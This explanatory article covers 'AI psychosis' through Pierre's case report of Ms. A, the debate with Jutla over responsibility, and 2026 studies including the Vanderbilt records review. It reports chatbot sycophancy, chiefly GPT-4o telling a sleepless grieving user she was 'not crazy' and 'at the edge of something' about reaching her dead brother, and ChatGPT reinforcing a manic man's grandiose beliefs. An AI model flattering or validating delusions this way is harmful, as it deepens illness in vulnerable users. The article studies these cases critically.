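Immersion could strengthen a delusion because more hours with a chatbot bring more agreement from it and leave less time for friends and relatives, who might disagree. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning also loses sleep, which can help bring on psychosis or mania even without a chatbot. If the bookkeeper had asked about her numbers for ten minutes and gone to bed, the same flattering reply might have done no harm.

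Pierre's cases can't establish a dose effect, because he had seen only a handful of patients who were already ill. To show one, researchers would need to compare people who use chatbots a little, a lot and almost constantly, and find that psychosis becomes more common at each step.

Heavy chatbot use might also be an early symptom of psychosis. Karthik Sarma, Pierre's co-author, gives the example of a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a sign of the mania rather than a cause of it. People who are becoming manic tend to sleep less and throw themselves into whatever interests them, so some would probably spend whole nights with a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that they may also be more likely to talk about their delusions while using one.

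Pierre accepts much of the most serious objection to the idea that chatbots cause psychosis. He and his co-authors point out that delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time. Some patients may have delusions about chatbots only because chatbots are now widely used, and the press coverage may partly reflect moral panic.

A chatbot, however, replies to its user, unlike a shower or a television newsreader who a patient thinks is sending him messages. Pierre and his co-authors argue from Ms. A's chat logs that the chatbot actively contributed to the formation of her delusions before her first admission. Even if they are right, she might have become ill without it, since a person who is already becoming ill could draw encouraging replies from a chatbot and then get worse because of them.

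Heavy use may therefore be both a symptom and a cause. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that people's existing vulnerabilities and the ways they use chatbots interact with features of the software, such as sycophancy, to contribute to delusional ideas. Sarma similarly told UCSF that some people might have become sick anyway, but that the chatbot made them sick sooner or more severely. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, though he says nobody knows for sure.

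Sarma and his colleagues are developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use to measure some of these ideas. It includes questions about whether people prefer a chatbot's company to that of family or friends, which is close to immersion, and how often they believe a chatbot over a human expert, which is close to deification. Sarma says that no single answer is necessarily a problem, but that a combination may be more worrying.

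He is also leading a study that invites patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, which researchers will compare with what they know about the patients' mental health. Dated logs could help show whether a patient's strange ideas came before or after the long sessions. Because the study recruits only patients, it can't show how many people spend just as long with chatbots and stay well, and a test of the dose effect would need to include those people.

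## The 2025 case report and the debate over responsibility

In late 2025, Pierre and three UCSF colleagues published *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report on a woman they call Ms. A, who became psychotic after staying up all night with ChatGPT. They knew of only one earlier case in the psychiatric literature, in which a patient took sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion and the chemical brought on psychosis. Ms. A took nothing on ChatGPT's advice. Her doctors also had her chat logs, so they could follow the belief as it formed without relying on her memory.

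### What happened to Ms. A

Ms. A was 26 and worked in medicine. She had diagnoses of major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. She knew from school and work how language models operate, but she had not used a chatbot before. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

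She started using GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after a stretch on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Some of her questions were mundane, but she also asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him, gave it more details of his life, and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

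ChatGPT told her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible. But it also listed many traces he had left online, and it said that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming available and that she could use them to make a program that talked like him. As she grew more convinced, it assured her that she wasn't crazy, that she was "at the edge of something", and that a door was waiting for her "to knock again in the right rhythm".

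Software that imitates a dead person does exist, as *You're Not Crazy* (2025), Awesome Capital's repost of a MedPage Today article, points out. But the chatbot mixed a fair description of such software with encouragement that made sense only if her brother could really be reached.

Several hours later Ms. A was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, which she took with a sedative for sleep as needed. She went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note that bipolar disorder was still possible.

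Her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted both of her old drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, told it to give her therapy, and talked with it at length about their relationship "to see if the boy liked me". By now her account had moved automatically to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, having slept little because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on cariprazine. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

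OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the case is evidence about ChatGPT as people used it in 2025.

### How much the case proves

Pierre and colleagues base their claim that ChatGPT helped form Ms. A's delusion on the chat logs, which they think show that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". Pierre later told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the idea arose only during the night of chatbot use, and that "there was no precursor". If so, ChatGPT was not merely responding to a delusion she already had.

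Most likely, though, she supplied the idea and the chatbot elaborated on it until she was sure. In one prompt quoted by Live Science, she asks the chatbot to help her unlock "what I'm supposed to find", so she already suspected that something was waiting for her. The chatbot's elaboration was still a real contribution, and the logs are good evidence of it.

They are much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without ChatGPT. She had a mood disorder, was taking a stimulant, had slept very little, and said she was prone to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues list all of these factors, and they think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a mania caused partly by lack of sleep. We can't identify the cause from her recovery, because the hospital changed her drugs and helped her sleep at the same time. Her relapse doesn't settle it either, since by then she was back on the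 stimulant, off the antipsychotic, short of sleep and using ChatGPT heavily again.

The relapse also weakens the case that the chatbot was a cause. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the view that its role was "more coincidental than causal". This evidence isn't decisive, because the belief about her brother dated from the first episode and didn't need GPT-5's help to form. Still, a less compliant chatbot was not enough to keep her well.

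Psychiatrists outside the case were also cautious. Paul Appelbaum of Columbia University told Live Science that it may be hard to tell in any one patient whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that had already begun. Akanksha Dadlani of Stanford said that a retrospective report can establish only correlation. Pierre told MedPage Today that psychosis "can arise in the setting of chatbot use" in people with no history of it. His statement is consistent with both comments because it is a claim about timing, not cause.

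Pierre's two warning signs, immersion and deification, do not fit Ms. A equally well. She certainly immersed herself, but her first episode followed a night or two of use, while many press accounts describe weeks. Her sleeplessness also began before her chatbot use, so it is impossible to say how much harm the long session did by itself.

Deification hardly fits her case. In the published account, she never treats ChatGPT as an infallible or godlike source. She complained that GPT-5 was harder to manipulate, which suggests she thought she was steering GPT-4o, and she named the program after a servant. Her wondering whether "the boy" liked her is closer to the ELIZA effect. Her belief that ChatGPT was testing her does credit it with some power, but that belief was already part of the psychosis. The case report's support for deification comes from experiments on other people.

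### Jutla's letter and Pierre's reply

Pierre and colleagues ended their report by recommending better sleep, "digital detoxes" and "enhanced AI literacy" for users, along with government regulation and safer products. In a letter to the journal in early 2026, Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, objected to the emphasis on literacy. He pointed out that Ms. A's extensive experience with language models and firm understanding of how they work had not protected her.

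Jutla thinks that people deify chatbots because companies encourage them to. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that a program that converses in text gives a strong impression of a mind, even to people who know better, and companies still chose that interface. They sell the programs as "AI", a term that recalls the thinking machines of film and television, and use mystical-looking logos. Their chief executives promise a "PhD-level expert" or something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Companies also have a financial incentive, since a user who trusts a chatbot as an oracle will keep paying for it. On this view, deification is a predictable result of design and marketing, and education can't undo it.

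Jutla compared the situation to commercial gambling, where the industry steered research and policy towards the "problem gambler" and away from its own practices. He worried that talk of AI literacy would likewise shift attention from chatbot companies to their users. He welcomed the call for regulation but thought that making individual products safer would miss the larger problem, the idea of "AI" that companies use to present them.

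In his published reply, Pierre agreed that companies have to change their products, and said they should make chatbots less sycophantic, train them to detect signs of mental illness and respond helpfully, and strengthen the warnings. But he held that responsibility is best shared between makers and consumers, as with tobacco and guns. He had taken this position before Jutla wrote, telling Yang and Young in August 2025 that he saw "a sort of shared responsibility", as for any consumer product.

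Pierre didn't expect AI companies to meet their share of the responsibility by choosing safer but less lucrative products, since they were struggling to make a profit and the US administration opposed regulating them. Industries like these, he wrote, have usually resisted safety measures that cut profits until governments or class-action lawsuits forced them to act. His main evidence about chatbots was the backlash from users against the less sycophantic GPT-5. He inferred that the quality that endangers a few people may also make chatbots popular with everyone else.

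The backlash is suggestive, but it shows only that some users disliked one change. OpenAI did release the less agreeable model, and in October 2025 it announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's responses to distress. By then it also faced heavy press coverage and a wrongful death lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a company would do without pressure. OpenAI had also acknowledged to PBS that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Pierre worries about such conversations, which a company can limit more easily than a sleepless user can.

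Some evidence suggests that the product matters. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study for which Jutla was corresponding author. All three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses to prompts containing psychotic ideas. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use, although the estimates for the versions overlapped. The difference could matter because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely than others to be poor.

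Pierre's reply leaves several of Jutla's points unanswered. He keeps AI literacy among the remedies without explaining what Ms. A should have known but didn't. He might have said that knowing how a language model predicts words is different from knowing that a chatbot will flatter you, which is reasonable but untested. He also doesn't address the claim that a conversational interface is misleading in itself, and every product change he proposes would leave that interface in place. He replaces the gambling comparison with tobacco and guns without addressing Jutla's reason for choosing gambling, which was that an industry can use the language of personal responsibility to protect itself.

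Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each man is trying to do. A psychiatrist can advise a patient to sleep and log off, but can't redesign ChatGPT. In *You're Not Crazy*, a video on the case that shares the report's title, Pierre again stresses moderation and AI literacy.

### The canary in the coal mine

Pierre had earlier called AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine", an early warning of a bigger danger. At the end of his reply, he explained that he feared chatbots which encourage delusions in a few vulnerable people may also encourage conspiracy theories, science denial and political falsehoods in many others. He expects the deliberate use of AI to spread such beliefs to do much more harm than AI-associated psychosis.

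Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, interviewed Pierre about chatbots and propaganda in January 2026. In the interview, *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy* (Frances, 2026), Pierre defines propaganda as disinformation that people spread on purpose to serve a political agenda. Propagandists used to need "troll farms", offices full of people posting under false names. Chatbots can now do the work more cheaply and write convincingly enough to pass for human. With personal data from social media, they can also tailor the message to each reader. Pierre's examples include Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine, Chinese efforts to sway Taiwan's 2024 elections, and AI-generated images that the Trump administration circulated.

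Pierre uses deification to connect the patients to the public. He thinks ordinary users also tend to accept whatever a chatbot tells them, and cites a Pew survey finding that most people who see an AI summary in a Google search don't click through to the sources. The survey is weak evidence for this, since someone who doesn't click may be satisfied, uninterested or in a hurry.

The canary comparison also links two rather different processes. Ms. A brought her own idea to a chatbot, which encouraged it, whereas a propagandist uses a chatbot to persuade other people of an idea. Sycophancy explains the first much better than the second, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would confirm opposing beliefs in different users. The comparison works best for someone who already half believes a conspiracy theory and asks a chatbot about it. It is still uncertain whether psychosis in a few users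 predicts anything about the beliefs of the rest.

Pierre told Frances that moral panics tend to follow new technologies and that he was mindful of becoming a "Chicken Little" who tells everyone the sky is falling. He thinks AI has great potential for good, but he wants regulation of the industry and more scrutiny of AI in areas from targeted advertising to military decisions. He criticised the White House's plan to deregulate AI and the closure of the Global Engagement Center, a State Department agency that countered foreign propaganda. He said he was "not particularly hopeful" about how things would end without a change of direction.

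### Evidence from 2026

Some psychiatrists have seen fewer cases of AI psychosis than the news led them to expect. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients, but it never came, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. They searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients, written between December 2022 and April 2026, for words related to AI. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes to see what part AI had played. Of the 73 patients left, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI with no record of chatbot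 use, and 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only cases in which a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues note that their figure is close to OpenAI's estimates, but the comparison means little because OpenAI's figure of 0.07% covers all weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse.

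Seventeen of the 28, or 61%, were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI and 18% of the harmless users. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages find their experiences confusing and are "hungry for answers". But 24 of the 28 had already had outpatient treatment, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

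Bergson and colleagues also sorted the cases by the chatbot's role, using categories that Torous had helped devise. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. This supports Pierre's 2025 estimate that chatbots exacerbate symptoms much more often than they induce them.

The raters placed no patient in the remaining category, "coauthor", which covers chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user through repeated exchanges. Yet it describes Ms. A's night with GPT-4o well. The raters had only clinicians' notes, and a doctor who hasn't read the conversation can hardly know what the user and the chatbot each contributed. Ms. A's case might also have looked like simple amplification if her doctors hadn't obtained the logs.

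Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model was notably sycophantic, but chatbot use was growing over the same period and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about it. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation. They also cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

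A Danish case is stronger evidence for induction than Ms. A's. Østergaard and Klaus Munkholm's *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

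This patient had neither the prescriptions nor the psychiatric history that complicate Ms. A's case. But first manic episodes often occur in the twenties without any chatbot use, and his heavy use could have been an early symptom as well as a cause.

The chat-log study that Sarma leads could help settle the order of events in such cases. UCSF announced it in January 2026 as joint work with Pierre, other UCSF colleagues and scientists at Stanford. Sarma hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis, which companies could use to restrict a user's access or, for children, to alert parents. The study could lead to the product changes that Jutla and Pierre want, although companies would still have to adopt them. Sarma has disclosed a relationship with OpenAI, according to Awesome Capital. In the fall 2026 issue of UCSF Magazine, he said the team was still recruiting patients and reported no findings.
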